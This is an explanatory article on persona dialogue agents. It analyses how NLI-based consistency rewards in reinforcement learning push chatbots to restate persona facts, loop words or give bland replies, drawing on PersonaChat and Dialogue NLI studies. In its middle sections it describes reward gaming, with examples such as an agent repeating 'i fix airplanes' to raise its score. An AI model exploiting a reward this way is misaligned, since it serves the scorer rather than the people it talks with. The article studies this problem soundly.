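# How rewards for persona consistency make dialogue agents repetitive and bland

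## Persona dialogue and the detection of contradictions

A persona dialogue agent is a chatbot that speaks as an invented character. Its developers give it a profile of about five short first-person sentences, called persona facts, such as "i work as a car salesman", and want its replies to fit them. Around 2019, researchers began training such agents with a consistency reward. A program compares each reply with the persona facts, raising the score when the reply implies a fact and lowering it when the reply contradicts one. In several experiments, this training made contradictions rarer. But a reply can also score well by repeating a fact that nobody asked about, or avoid the penalty by making no claims, so the conversation can be repetitive or bland.

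*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) gives examples of a contradiction and a recital. In the contradiction, the character is a 40-year-old car salesman who hates his job and is planning a divorce. The partner writes "hi, want to be friends?" and the agent, trained only to imitate human replies, answers that it would love to, then adds "i'm 50 years old". The reply is fluent, friendly and on topic, but it gets the character's age wrong.

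In the second example, the character fixes airplanes for a living, prefers vinyl records and drives junk cars. Mesgar and colleagues trained this agent only on a consistency score. To "hi how are you doing?" it replies that it is fine, is a mechanic and fixes airplanes. Asked about hobbies, it mentions the vinyl records and then the planes again. When the partner writes "sounds cool", the agent says "i also fix airplanes" twice and "i also fix them" twice. None of this contradicts the profile. Mesgar and colleagues built the agent to see what the score does in isolation, and their full method adds other scores to limit its effect.

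### PersonaChat

The profiles in both examples come from PersonaChat, a set of conversations that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They criticized the chatbots of the time for having no consistent personality, having little memory of the conversation, and often giving non-specific answers like "I don't know". Profiles were therefore meant from the start to make chatbots less bland as well as more consistent.

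Dialogue models lacked a personality because they learned from thousands of people with different biographies. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives the example of a model that may answer "how old are you?" with 23, 27 or 40, because all three appear in its training data. An earlier remedy, in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), attached a learned vector of numbers to each speaker, but the model could still contradict itself about its age or college major. A written profile has the advantage that anyone can read it and check a reply against it.

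Zhang and colleagues showed one group of workers a single example persona (a vegetarian who likes swimming and the band Maroon 5, among other things) and asked them to describe a made-up character in five sentences of at most 15 words each. Other workers wrote alternative versions of the resulting 1,155 personas to discourage copying. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona that the partner could not see, and briefly told them to chat naturally and find out about their partner. Workers in an early trial talked too much about their own personas, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The dataset contains 162,064 utterances in 10,907 dialogues.

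In the paper's sample conversation, one worker plays a skier whose spouse no longer likes them, and who has visited Mexico four times this year, hates Mexican food and likes Cheetos. The other plays an artist who has four children and a new cat, enjoys walking and loves *Game of Thrones*. The artist mentions that the family is about to watch the show. The skier asks how old the children are and, when asked in return, says they have none "at the moment". The artist jokes that this just means more popcorn for the skier, who replies, "And Cheetos at the moment!"

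Over twelve messages, the skier uses one persona fact out of five and the artist uses three. The skier also makes up two details that the profile neither states nor rules out, having no children and having little time for television. One dialogue is weak evidence about the other 10,906, and Zhang and colleagues presumably picked a good one. Still, it shows people doing the task well. They mention a few facts where they fit, and much of their talk has nothing to do with the profiles.

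Researchers still use the PersonaChat dataset. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) reports a study of persona overuse in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and other large language models, tested on PersonaChat. These text models can follow a persona from their prompt without further training. Zhang and colleagues had to correct persona overuse in their human workers too.

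### Why imitation leaves contradictions

The simplest way to build a persona agent is to put the profile in front of the conversation and train a model to predict what the human wrote next. The training loss for one reply is

loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)]

where w₁ to wₙ are the words of the human reply, and each p is the probability that the model assigns to that word given the profile, the conversation and the earlier words of the reply. Training adjusts the model to make this sum smaller.

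Suppose the profile gives the age as 40 and the human wrote "i am 40". If the model assigned "40" a probability of 0.1, that word adds about 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms), whether the other 0.9 went to "forty", which would have been correct, or to "50", which is false. The word "sure" would add the same amount if the model gave it a probability of 0.1 and put most of the rest on "okay". Mesgar and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't distinguish a serious error from an unimportant one, such as the choice among synonyms. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that supervised training encourages good examples but never punishes contradictions.

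A model can lower its loss by learning to use the profile, since copying "40" from it would make the human reply easier to predict. The effect on the loss is small, though, because few words in a typical reply depend on any persona fact.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) tested whether a dialogue model trained by imitation rated contradictions as less likely than harmless sentences. They used perplexity, the usual measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 12 corresponds roughly to a choice among 12 equally likely words at each step. The model reached 11.4 on PersonaChat, in line with the best systems of the day. The researchers then gave it a sentence and compared possible follow-ups. Those that contradicted the sentence had an average perplexity of 12.5, while unrelated, harmless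 ones averaged 36.7. When one of each was compared, the harmless follow-up had the lower perplexity only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wording that contradictions share with the original sentence. In one of their examples, the original sentence mentions 12 years in real estate, and the model rated a near copy with "fifteen years" as likelier than a correct paraphrase.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, found the same insensitivity in three leading persona models. Each model ranked 31 candidate replies, including the real human reply and ten contradictions, and all three put a contradiction first far more often than the human reply. For a persona that included the sentence "I am a blonde girl with short hair", the model preferred a reply containing "brown", which had a perplexity of 17, to the human reply containing "blonde", which had a perplexity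 of 462. Over many such pairs, perplexity averaged 106.7 for the contradicting words and 280.1 for the right ones. These averages overstate the problem somewhat, because Kim and colleagues took the contradicting words from replies that had already ranked first for their low perplexity. Li and colleagues' comparison does not have this flaw and supports the same conclusion.

### Three labels and where they come from

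If the loss cannot pick out contradictions, something else has to. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) proposed to treat the problem as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. There are three possible labels:

- **Entailment:** the premise implies the hypothesis. A speaker who says that music "helps me focus for my chess tournaments" likes to play chess.
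- **Neutral:** the premise settles nothing about the hypothesis. "My vehicle is older model car" leaves open whether "i have pets" is true.
- **Contradiction:** the two do not go together. "Height is missing from my stature" clashes with "i am 7 foot tall".

For persona agents, Welleck and colleagues defined contradiction more broadly than logic does. They labeled two sentences contradictory if the same persona would be unlikely to say both, so "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor", although a person could be both.

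To train a classifier, Welleck and colleagues made 310,110 labelled pairs of sentences from PersonaChat. Workers reduced every persona sentence to a triple of subject, relation and object, so "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program attached the same triples to utterances from the conversations by looking for the object word or a close match in wording. Rules about the triples then determined each pair's label, without people judging the pairs individually.

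| Label | Rule | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Both sentences have the same triple | 100,000 |
| Neutral | One sentence has no triple, as with "how are you today?" | 50,000 |
| Neutral | The triples match two different facts of one persona | 30,000 |
| Neutral | The relations are independent, as with owning a car and having a pet | 20,000 |
| Contradiction | The relations clash, as with liking and disliking cooking | 21,716 |
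| Contradiction | The objects clash, as with short and tall | 78,394 |
| Contradiction | A number differs, as with three sisters and four | 10,000 |

Under these rules, entailment means roughly "states the same fact", so a paraphrase of a persona fact is a clear example. Each label also depends only on the two sentences being compared, so whether the partner had asked about chess doesn't affect it.

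Automatic labelling introduced errors. Welleck and colleagues had three workers check each of the 16,500 test pairs and kept the 12,376 on which at least two agreed with the automatic label. About a quarter of the test pairs failed this check, and the training pairs were not checked this way. On the remaining test pairs, their best classifier was right 92% of the time. A similar classifier trained on an older NLI dataset based on image captions was right on only 47% of the same pairs, which explains why later work on personas kept returning to Dialogue NLI. *MoCoRP* (2025) still cites it as material for consistency research, along with DECODE, a newer contradiction dataset.

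### Training on a score

Welleck and colleagues first used their classifier to filter a dialogue model's replies. The model ranked a list of ready-made replies, and the classifier lowered the rank of any that seemed to contradict a persona fact. On a test set about possessions, pets and family, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9%. In live conversations, human judges marked 16% of the agent's utterances as contradictions, down from 25% without the classifier. Both of these figures are statistically corrected for harsh and lenient judges.

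A filter can only choose among the replies it is given, and it doesn't change the underlying model. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, wanted to improve a model that writes its own sentences. In one of their examples, an agent's profile includes a 2015 Honda Civic, but when its partner complains about the cost of parking, the agent replies, "Well, I don't have a car. Bike instead lol." A score for natural-sounding English would not penalize this contradiction.

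Ordinary training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the model's parameters change. A classifier's output on a finished sentence doesn't change smoothly, because the sentence is a string of separate word choices. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a smooth loss. The model writes a reply, a scorer gives it a numerical grade, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-graded replies more probable and low-graded ones less probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

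Mesgar and colleagues grade the whole reply at once. A second component, the critic, predicts the grade, and the size of the update depends on how far the actual grade is above or below the prediction. With a single grade for a reply of up to 20 words, it is hard to tell which word earned it. Song and colleagues therefore have the model complete the unfinished reply in several ways after each word, and average the grades of the completions.

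Earlier work had also trained chatbots with reinforcement learning, but its rewards targeted other faults. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* describes a 2016 system whose reward penalised turns likely to draw a dull answer such as "I don't know", penalised consecutive turns that were too similar, and favoured turns that related to what came before. That system had no persona facts to check. Later consistency rewards did check such facts, but any protection against dullness or repetition had to come from additional terms.

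In this kind of training, the model learns from replies it generates itself, so it can arrive at ones that no human would write but that the scorer rates highly, as in the airplane mechanic example. Shea and Yu call this the online form and warn that the model degenerates unless the scorers also impose strong constraints on fluency. Their offline alternative trains only on replies that people wrote. They matched Dialogue NLI to PersonaChat and left out the neutral replies, which gave them about 42,000 human replies. Each has a reward of 1 if it entails a persona fact and −1 if it contradicts one. In one positive example, the partner is going to chase cheetahs to stay in shape, and the reply is "you must be very fast. hunting is one of my favorite hobbies."

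*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same cycle but replaces the classifier with a large language model, which grades each utterance between 0 and 1 for consistency. The model being trained receives the whole conversation so far as context. The paper reports significantly less inconsistency over long dialogues than with supervised training or prompting alone.

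## What a consistency reward pays for

A consistency reward turns several classifier outputs into one number. The classifier compares the reply with each persona fact separately, so a profile of five facts produces five sets of confidence scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Researchers have combined these outputs in different ways, and the choice affects which replies score best.

### The formulas

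Song and colleagues use only the highest entailment confidence and the highest contradiction confidence:

consistency reward = max(E₁, …, Eₙ) − max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

Here n is the number of persona facts, Eᵢ is the classifier's confidence that the reply entails fact i, and Cᵢ is its confidence that the reply contradicts fact i. Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the reward lies between −1 and 1.

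This formula is stricter than the goal Song and colleagues set at the start of their paper, where a reply is consistent if its label is entailment or neutral against every fact. They later describe the ideal reply as natural and entailing the persona, and the formula follows that description. A neutral reply therefore receives a reward of about zero, even though it is consistent by their definition.

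Mesgar and colleagues average over the whole profile:

consistency reward = (E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n − β × (C₁ + … + Cₙ)/n

The number β makes the penalty for a contradiction larger than the reward for an entailment. Mesgar and colleagues set it to 2, reasoning that a contradiction is a serious error, while a reply that entails nothing may be acceptable. Their reward ranges from −2 to 1.

Shea and Yu fix the reward for a human reply at 1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction. They build each training item around one Dialogue NLI pair, which consists of a PersonaChat utterance and a persona fact. They add that fact to the speaker's profile and remove any existing facts that might clash with it. The reward multiplies the adjustment that training makes for each reply, so the neutral replies they dropped, whose reward they consider to be zero, would have had no effect.

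### A worked example

Suppose an agent has four persona facts: "i repair bicycles", "i have two cats", "i grew up in ohio" and "i hate mushrooms". Its partner writes, "it finally snowed here!" The table gives scores for five possible replies. The profile, replies and confidences are invented, and any confidence not shown in the table is zero. The "average" column uses Mesgar and colleagues' formula with β = 2, and the "maximum" column uses Song and colleagues' formula. The last column gives Shea and Yu's reward, assuming that a person wrote the reply and that its label matches the classifier's most confident answer.

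| Reply | Classifier output | Average | Maximum | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i repair bicycles." | 0.9 entailment on one fact | 0.225 | 0.9 | 1 |
| "i repair bicycles and i have two cats." | 0.9 entailment on each of two facts | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |
| "oh, that's lovely!" | neutral on every fact | 0 | 0 | dropped |
| "i used to go sledding in vermont." | 0.1 contradiction on the Ohio fact | −0.05 | −0.1 | dropped |
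| "i grew up in texas." | 0.9 contradiction on the Ohio fact | −0.45 | −0.9 | −1 |

The average for the second reply, for example, is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45, and the average for the sledding reply is −2 × 0.1/4 = −0.05.

Most people would probably prefer the sledding reply. It responds to the news about the snow and tells the partner something new, and an Ohioan can have gone sledding in Vermont. Under both the average and the maximum, it scores lower than "oh, that's lovely!" and much lower than the irrelevant remark about bicycles. Without the classifier's mistake, it would have scored zero, the same as the polite filler. It could not have scored higher, because a detail missing from the profile cannot count as entailment under the Dialogue NLI rules.

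An agent could combine a persona fact with something new, as in "i repair bicycles, and today someone brought me one with skis on it". This would be a much better reply than the first one in the table, but the part about the skis adds nothing to the reward and could cause the classifier to misclassify the reply.

None of the formulas include the partner's message, so for a given profile, the same reply gets the highest consistency score whether the partner mentions snow, asks about hobbies or says goodbye.

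### Averages and maximums

Taking the average rewards an agent for packing several facts into one reply. Stating two facts gives twice the reward of stating one, and stating all four at 0.9 confidence would give a reward of 0.9. Under the maximum, an agent that has stated one fact with high confidence gets almost no extra reward for adding the other three.

Summing scores across facts can also hide a contradiction. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) points this out for the C score, an evaluation measure that adds 1 for each fact a reply entails and subtracts 1 for each fact it contradicts. In the paper's example, a reply that entails one of five facts and contradicts none scores 1, while a reply that entails three and contradicts one scores 2.

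Mesgar and colleagues' heavier penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the classifier were certain about every label, the first reply would score 1/5 = 0.2 under their formula and the second would score 3/5 − 2 × 1/5 = 0.2, so the agent could make up for a contradiction by reciting two extra facts. Under Song and colleagues' formula, the first reply would score 1 and the second 0.

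The maximum has a weakness too, because it counts a single false alarm in full. The classifier's mistaken 0.1 on the Ohio fact lowers the sledding reply's reward by 0.1 under the maximum but by 0.05 under the average, even with the doubled penalty. A longer profile widens the difference, since the average divides one mistake by the number of facts, while each extra fact gives the maximum another chance to pick up a mistake.

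### The bonus favours restating and the penalty favours silence

The entailment bonus and the contradiction penalty encourage different behavior in an agent, which is easiest to see by removing one of them from Song and colleagues' formula.

With only the bonus, both bicycle replies score 0.9 and everything else scores zero, including the false claim about Texas. This rewards the agent for reciting its profile but doesn't penalize it for contradictions. With only the penalty, both bicycle replies and the polite filler score zero, the sledding reply scores -0.1 and the Texas reply scores -0.9. The agent now gets no reward for mentioning its profile. It does best by avoiding any claim that the classifier could mistake for a contradiction, and the simplest way to do that is to make no claims.

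Before these rewards existed, Welleck and colleagues built a filter that penalized contradictions but gave no bonuses. It lowered a candidate reply's score in proportion to the classifier's highest contradiction confidence. With their settings, a top-ranked reply with a contradiction confidence of 1 would drop to tenth place. Restated facts and polite fillers were not penalized, so their order relative to each other still came from the dialogue model. The filter applied the penalty only when the classifier's chosen label was contradiction, so the sledding reply, with a contradiction confidence of 0.1, would have kept its place. Song and colleagues' formula and Mesgar and colleagues' formula both use the raw confidences, so even a low contradiction confidence reduces the reward.

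Shea and Yu make a similar criticism of unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give contradictions a low probability. They object that it treats entailing and neutral replies as equally good. Their own reward of 1 for entailment is meant to correct this, but it again gives the model a reason to restate its persona.

How much the penalty discourages new content depends on how often the classifier makes mistakes. Mesgar and colleagues' classifier correctly labeled 93.6% of the human-checked Dialogue NLI test pairs. Each reply has to pass four or five such comparisons, one for each persona fact.

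Some errors come from the labelling rules rather than the classifier. The rule about clashing objects covers places of origin, favourite foods and previous professions, although many people have had several professions. An agent is therefore more likely to lose points for adding a new detail about its working life than for adding one about the weather.

In one example from Shea and Yu's training data, the speaker's profile includes "i was born in london". The partner says television helps them forget that they don't like their family, and the speaker answers that they wish they had a big family and that they "grew up in a very small town". A real person wrote this reply, but it has a reward of −1, presumably because it mentions the small town. It fits the conversation well, and someone born in London could easily have grown up somewhere smaller.

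The penalty matters even when the classifier makes no mistakes, because the agent itself may get a fact wrong. Suppose it is considering a claim about where it grew up and has a probability q of getting it right. Under the average with n facts, a correct claim at 0.9 confidence earns 0.9/n and a false one costs β × 0.9/n. The claim is worth making, compared with a filler that earns zero, only if

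q > β × (1 − q), which means q > β/(1 + β)

With β = 2, making a claim is better than staying silent only if the claim has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Under Song and colleagues' formula, where the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct claim, the threshold is one half. Raising β to 9 would raise the threshold to 90%.

An agent that can copy accurately from its profile easily meets these thresholds, so the bonus should usually outweigh the penalty. Similarly, Mesgar and colleagues expect their consistency score to discourage generic replies such as "I don't know", because no persona fact entails them.

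Their training method supports the argument because it compares each reward with the critic's prediction. Their classifier labeled 11.14% of the comparisons between the supervised agent's replies and its persona facts as entailments and 1.82% as contradictions. If each of these labels were certain, the agent's average consistency reward before reinforcement learning would have been about 0.1114 − 2 × 0.0182 = 0.075. Once the critic has learned to predict that average, every neutral reply earns less than predicted, because its reward is zero, and the consistency score makes it less likely in future. "I don't know" and a good story about sledding are discouraged equally, while a reply that restates a persona fact is favored over both.

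### Repetition across turns

The formulas also don't include earlier replies. If the bicycle mechanic says "i repair bicycles" on three consecutive turns, the average gives a reward of 0.225 each time, for a total of 0.675. Three different facts, one per turn, would give the same total.

The agent's input includes the conversation, so it could learn to avoid repeating itself, but a consistency reward gives it no incentive to. Mesgar and colleagues describe their work as covering a single round of dialogue and suggest that the next step might be to keep replies both consistent and diverse over multiple rounds.

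*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* does look at whole conversations, and its training reward has no entailment bonus. A large language model judges each utterance, giving it 1 if it is consistent with the persona prompt and 0 if it isn't. If the judge treats harmless remarks as consistent, "i repair bicycles", "oh, that's lovely!" and the sledding reply would all score 1, so restating a fact would bring no extra reward. The judge may still wrongly mark new content as inconsistent, and the paper acknowledges that its method may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective.

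The paper also defines a measure that scores each utterance against all of the agent's earlier ones and uses the lowest score, so a conflict with any earlier utterance is enough to fail. An exact repetition can still get the top score because it doesn't conflict with the original.

A third measure in the same paper suits conversation better. It checks whether the conversation so far leads to the right answers to a set of questions about the persona, such as how comfortable a patient is in social settings. Once the agent has stated a fact, it remains in the conversation and can support the right answer at every later turn, so repeating it should gain little. The researchers chose the simpler comparison with the persona prompt for their training, partly because it took less computation.

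### How close training comes to the optimum

Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising only a reward makes a language model collapse into a degenerate distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the resulting model as producing a small set of texts with the highest reward. For a consistency reward, those texts would be restated persona facts. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original word probabilities. Neither Song and colleagues' reward nor Mesgar and colleagues' has this penalty, but both add other terms.

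Song and colleagues add a score for how human a reply sounds. Their full reward is 0.4 times this naturalness score plus 0.6 times the consistency reward. The naturalness score cannot exceed 1, so a neutral reply, which earns no consistency reward, scores at most 0.4. A stilted reply that entails a persona fact with 0.9 confidence and contradicts nothing gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from consistency alone. An agent therefore still maximizes the full reward by stating a persona fact in every reply.

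The trained agent came nowhere near this. A separate classifier found that 19.07% of its replies entailed a persona fact, compared with 13.23% for the same generator without the reward and 48% for human replies in the test set. By this measure, the agent mentioned its persona too rarely at the start, and the reward moved it closer to the human rate. The percentages don't show whether the facts suited the conversation, but they do show that an agent with an incentive to restate its persona at every turn can still restate it less often than people do.

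One likely reason is that Song and colleagues alternated updates from the reward with ordinary imitation of human replies, because they found that updates from the reward alone were unstable. About half of those human replies were neutral towards the persona, and imitating them would make the agent reply more as humans do.

Mesgar and colleagues' full reward gives consistency a weight of 0.4 and averages the consistency score over all the facts. Restating one fact out of four at 0.9 confidence adds only 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.09. The other terms share a weight of 0.6, so a restatement that reads badly or ignores the partner could easily lose more reward than it gains. They also trained the agent with this reward for only one pass through the data. The share of comparisons that the classifier labelled as entailment rose modestly, from 11.14% to 14.81%. The repetitive airplane mechanic was an agent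 they trained on the consistency score alone.

Removing the other terms doesn't always have such a large effect. As a baseline for their own method, Shea and Yu trained BlenderBot 3, an open-source chatbot from Meta, with Song and colleagues' consistency reward and no naturalness score. They then had it rank 31 candidate replies in each of 542 conversations. After training, it ranked a reply that matched the right persona fact first 30.4% of the time, up from 29.5%, and a contradiction first 31.2% of the time, up from 30.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

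This result shows that training on a consistency score can leave an agent's preferences almost unchanged, but it is weak evidence that the incentive is harmless. Shea and Yu's scorer for this baseline was trained on a general NLI dataset instead of Dialogue NLI, so it may have scored persona dialogue inaccurately. A ranking test also can't measure whether an agent repeats itself when it writes its own replies.

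Shea and Yu's main method trains only on human replies, which keeps the model from learning strange sentences of its own, but the reward still favours replies about the persona. A reply receives a positive reward only if it entails a persona fact, so a reply that only asks the partner a question or only reacts to their news never receives one.

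## Restating persona facts

Restating means repeating or paraphrasing a persona fact whether or not the conversation calls for it. Identifying it requires looking at a reply's context as well as its wording. In an example from Song and colleagues, the agent's profile includes "I only listen to country music". The partner asks what sort of music it listens to, and it replies, "My favorite is country, what about you?" The reply is relevant self-disclosure because the partner asked for the fact. The same reply to a remark about the weather would be restating.

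A word loop is a different fault, in which an agent keeps repeating a word or phrase within a single reply, such as "yes yes yes yes", whether or not it states a persona fact. An agent that answers every message with "i fix airplanes" is restating a fact but not looping, because the phrase appears only once in each reply.

All three can occur in the same reply. In the airplane mechanic's answer about hobbies, from Mesgar and colleagues, the mention of vinyl records is relevant and the mention of planes restates a persona fact. The agent then repeats "i also fix" until the reply breaks off mid-sentence, presumably because it has reached the 20-token limit.

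Li and colleagues examined replies from an agent trained by imitation on PersonaChat conversations. They found that 11.3% of the word sequences in a reply also appeared in the persona or the earlier conversation, and 2.1% were duplicates within the reply, compared with 0.04% duplicates in human replies. The overlap with the persona and earlier conversation is the closer measure of restating, but it also counts words taken from the partner and misses paraphrases. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) describes separate controls for repeating words from the chatbot's own earlier messages and for repeating words within the current reply. The control for earlier messages would catch an agent that mentions airplanes on every turn.

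### An agent trained only on consistency

Mesgar and colleagues compared five versions of their agent. They trained four of them on a single score each:

- **Consistency:** the consistency reward, averaged over the persona facts.
- **Topic:** how similar the reply is to the partner's last message, measured by comparing vectors that represent the two texts.
- **Fluency:** how probable the reply is under a language model trained on PersonaChat.
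- **Non-repetition:** the share of words in the reply that are not repeats.

The fifth version used a weighted mixture of all four. The table gives results on conversations held out from this stage of training. The entailing, neutral and contradicting columns are percentages of comparisons between a reply and one persona fact. The last column measures word overlap between the agent's reply and the human reply, from 0 to 100.

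| Training score | Repeated words | Entailing | Neutral | Contradicting | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 36.20% | 34.02% | 64.62% | 1.36% | 16.34 |
| Topic only | 13.36% | 12.24% | 86.34% | 1.42% | 16.12 |
| Fluency only | 12.21% | 0.46% | 99.35% | 0.20% | 12.77 |
| Non-repetition only | 1.62% | 3.53% | 95.90% | 0.57% | 17.91 |
| Weighted mixture | 9.61% | 14.14% | 84.54% | 1.32% | 20.75 |

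The agent trained only on consistency contradicted its persona about as often as the one trained on the mixture. The big difference is in entailment, which was 20 percentage points higher. Mesgar and colleagues define an overall consistency measure as the percentage of entailments minus the percentage of contradictions. By that formula the consistency-only agent scores 32.66 and the mixture scores 12.82, and the whole gap comes from entailment. (The summary column in their own table follows a different scale, and two of its values appear to be swapped.)

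Even the agent trained only to stay on topic contradicted its persona at nearly the same rate, although its reward did not depend on the persona. However, the consistency-only agent made many more claims about its persona, so it had more chances to get one wrong. Among the comparisons that the classifier labeled as either entailment or contradiction, about 4% were contradictions for this agent and 9% for the mixture. Its individual claims were therefore more accurate, at least according to the classifier used to train it.

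Song and colleagues got a different result when they trained their generator on the consistency reward without the naturalness score. The share of replies that contradicted the persona fell from 12.08% to 7.19%, while the share that entailed a persona fact rose from 13.23% to 17.13%. The drop in contradictions was slightly larger than the rise in entailments. Their generator had often contradicted its persona before this training, so it had more to gain from avoiding contradictions. They also evaluated the replies with a separate classifier, so it is less likely that the agent had merely learned the quirks of the one that scored it during training.

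The 34% figure for Mesgar and colleagues' agent is higher than it may look, because each persona fact is counted separately. The agent's average reply entailed about 1.4 facts from a four-fact profile, or 1.7 from a five-fact profile. The agent trained on the mixture averaged 0.6 and 0.7, respectively.

The repetition figure counts repeated words only within one reply, so an agent could say "i fix airplanes" on every turn and score 0%. Mesgar and colleagues describe the measure as covering words repeated "in a row", but their formula counts any repeated words. By a simple count, the mechanic's first reply has 5 repeats in 14 words, or 36%, which matches the agent's average. Its last reply has 11 repeats in 16 words, or 69%.

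A second dialogue from the same experiment is more extreme. The profile contains only the fact "i like hunting", and the agent answers both "hi how are you doing?" and a question about its hobbies with the word "hunting" five times. The average repetition rate suggests that most replies were less repetitive.

### Why the agent repeats itself

The entailment bonus explains the restating more easily than the loops. Once the classifier is confident that "i fix airplanes" entails the fact about airplanes, repeating it can add very little to the bonus. Mesgar and colleagues say the agent repeats "hunting" to maximize its reward. This could be true if each repetition makes the classifier slightly more confident, but they don't report its confidence for one "hunting" and for five.

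Another possible cause of the loops is that the agent's reward no longer includes a fluency or non-repetition score. The topic-only agent also trained without these scores, but it repeated only 13.36% of its words, compared with 36.20% for the consistency-only agent. Their absence is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the consistency score probably encourages loops in some way. However, there is only one reported result for each version, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary if the training were repeated.

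The agent seems to have settled on a habit that earned a high enough reward, even though listing all four facts would have earned more than repeating one. In the published dialogue, the mechanic never mentions its junk cars or its belief that hard work could fix the world.

The underlying dialogue model also came with a filter meant to stop it from copying word sequences from its persona facts or earlier messages. Mesgar and colleagues don't give the length of the sequences it blocks. The mechanic still says "i fix airplanes", the first three words of the persona fact, and a filter on wording would allow a paraphrase anyway.

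The table doesn't include the supervised agent that all five versions started from. On a different set of conversations, that agent repeated 9% of its words and had an entailment rate of 11.14%. The agent trained on the mixture had similar repetition and entailment rates on both sets, so they can be roughly compared. The comparison suggests that training on consistency alone roughly quadrupled repetition and tripled entailment.

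It is harder to say whether a large language model would respond the same way. The training in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency in open-ended conversation by 58.5%, and the score stayed high as conversations grew to 60 turns. The reward has no entailment bonus, but the main results don't include a measure of repetition, so the improvement could still have come from better replies, more restating or both. The paper does list "rigid persona adherence" among the things future work should move beyond.

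### How often people mention their personas

People playing a persona also talk about it, so a high entailment rate is not a fault in itself. Song and colleagues used a classifier and measured a rate of 48% for human replies. In *DEEPCOPY*, Yavuz, Chao and colleagues (2019) used human raters, who found a persona fact in 49% of human replies. Because the two methods agree closely, the true rate is probably around one half.

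Song and colleagues' trained agent reached only 19%, well below this. Some of its matches may have been accidental, since a model that never saw the persona still reached 8.37%. A remark about loving music, for example, will fit many profiles.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Mesgar and colleagues' figures, because Song and colleagues count a reply as entailing if it matches any persona fact, while Mesgar and colleagues count each fact separately. But the human rate can be roughly converted. If 48% of human replies mention the persona, those replies would have to entail about three facts each to match the consistency-only agent's 34%. This is very unlikely, since workers could write at most 15 words per message. To match the 14% of the agent trained on the mixture, the replies would need to entail only 1.2 to 1.5 facts each, which is plausible.

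The agent trained only on consistency therefore almost certainly mentioned its persona more than people do. The agent trained on the mixture may have been close to the human rate. The two studies used different classifiers and different conversations, so the conversion is too rough to establish small differences.

The human rate is unusually high for small talk because Zhang and colleagues asked the workers to get to know each other. Mesgar and colleagues describe revealing the partners' personas as the goal of these dialogues, and say the large weight they gave to consistency fits this goal.

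The same instructions produced some forced self-disclosure when Zhang and colleagues later had workers talk to chatbots. One worker played a doctor and bodybuilder who eats a lot of meat, has one brother and has a mother who works as a secretary. The chatbot, trained on film subtitles, rambled about its name, and the worker replied, "My secretary mother would have made note of all of that." The worker used four of the five facts in seven messages. The remark about the mother fits the conversation, but it is hard to imagine anyone making it without a profile.

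### The rewritten personas

Zhang and colleagues told workers not to copy their profiles, but expected some copying to happen unintentionally. They worried that this would make the task too easy for models, which could find the right reply by matching words, so a program showed workers an error message when it detected copied text.

Other workers wrote alternative personas, listing related facts that might be true of the same person. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but keeping the word "Ford" would trigger a warning.

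The rewritten personas provided a test of how much the models relied on shared words. One model picked the real human reply from a list of 20 correctly 31.8% of the time without a persona, 50.9% with the original persona and 35.4% with the rewritten one. Removing the shared words therefore removed about four fifths of the persona's benefit.

Part of this drop may reflect lost information, because a fan of Michael Jordan might not like basketball in general. Still, the size of the drop suggests that workers often reused words from their profiles, despite the instructions and the error messages. An agent that imitates these conversations will learn to reuse profile words too.

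### Copying without a consistency reward

Agents restated their personas before anyone trained them on a consistency reward. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample dialogues, the agent's profile describes an introverted writer of romance novels who lives on a faraway island with two cats. The agent, which chooses its replies from a list of messages written by people, mentions writing in six of its seven messages. Some of these are good answers, since the partner asks whether it has published anything and what its novel is about. But when the partner says they like to read and spend most of their time watching football, the agent replies that it is an author for a living. It also contradicts its profile by saying that it has no pets.

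Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's messages reflected its human partner less when the agent had a profile of its own. They tested whether a simple program could tell which profile the partner had by reading only the agent's messages. The program's error rate was 11.2% when the agent had no profile and 25.4% when it had one, where guessing would give about 50%. They suggest that the agent without a profile responded more to its partner because it wasn't focused on talking about itself. If so, giving an agent a profile can by itself make the agent less responsive.

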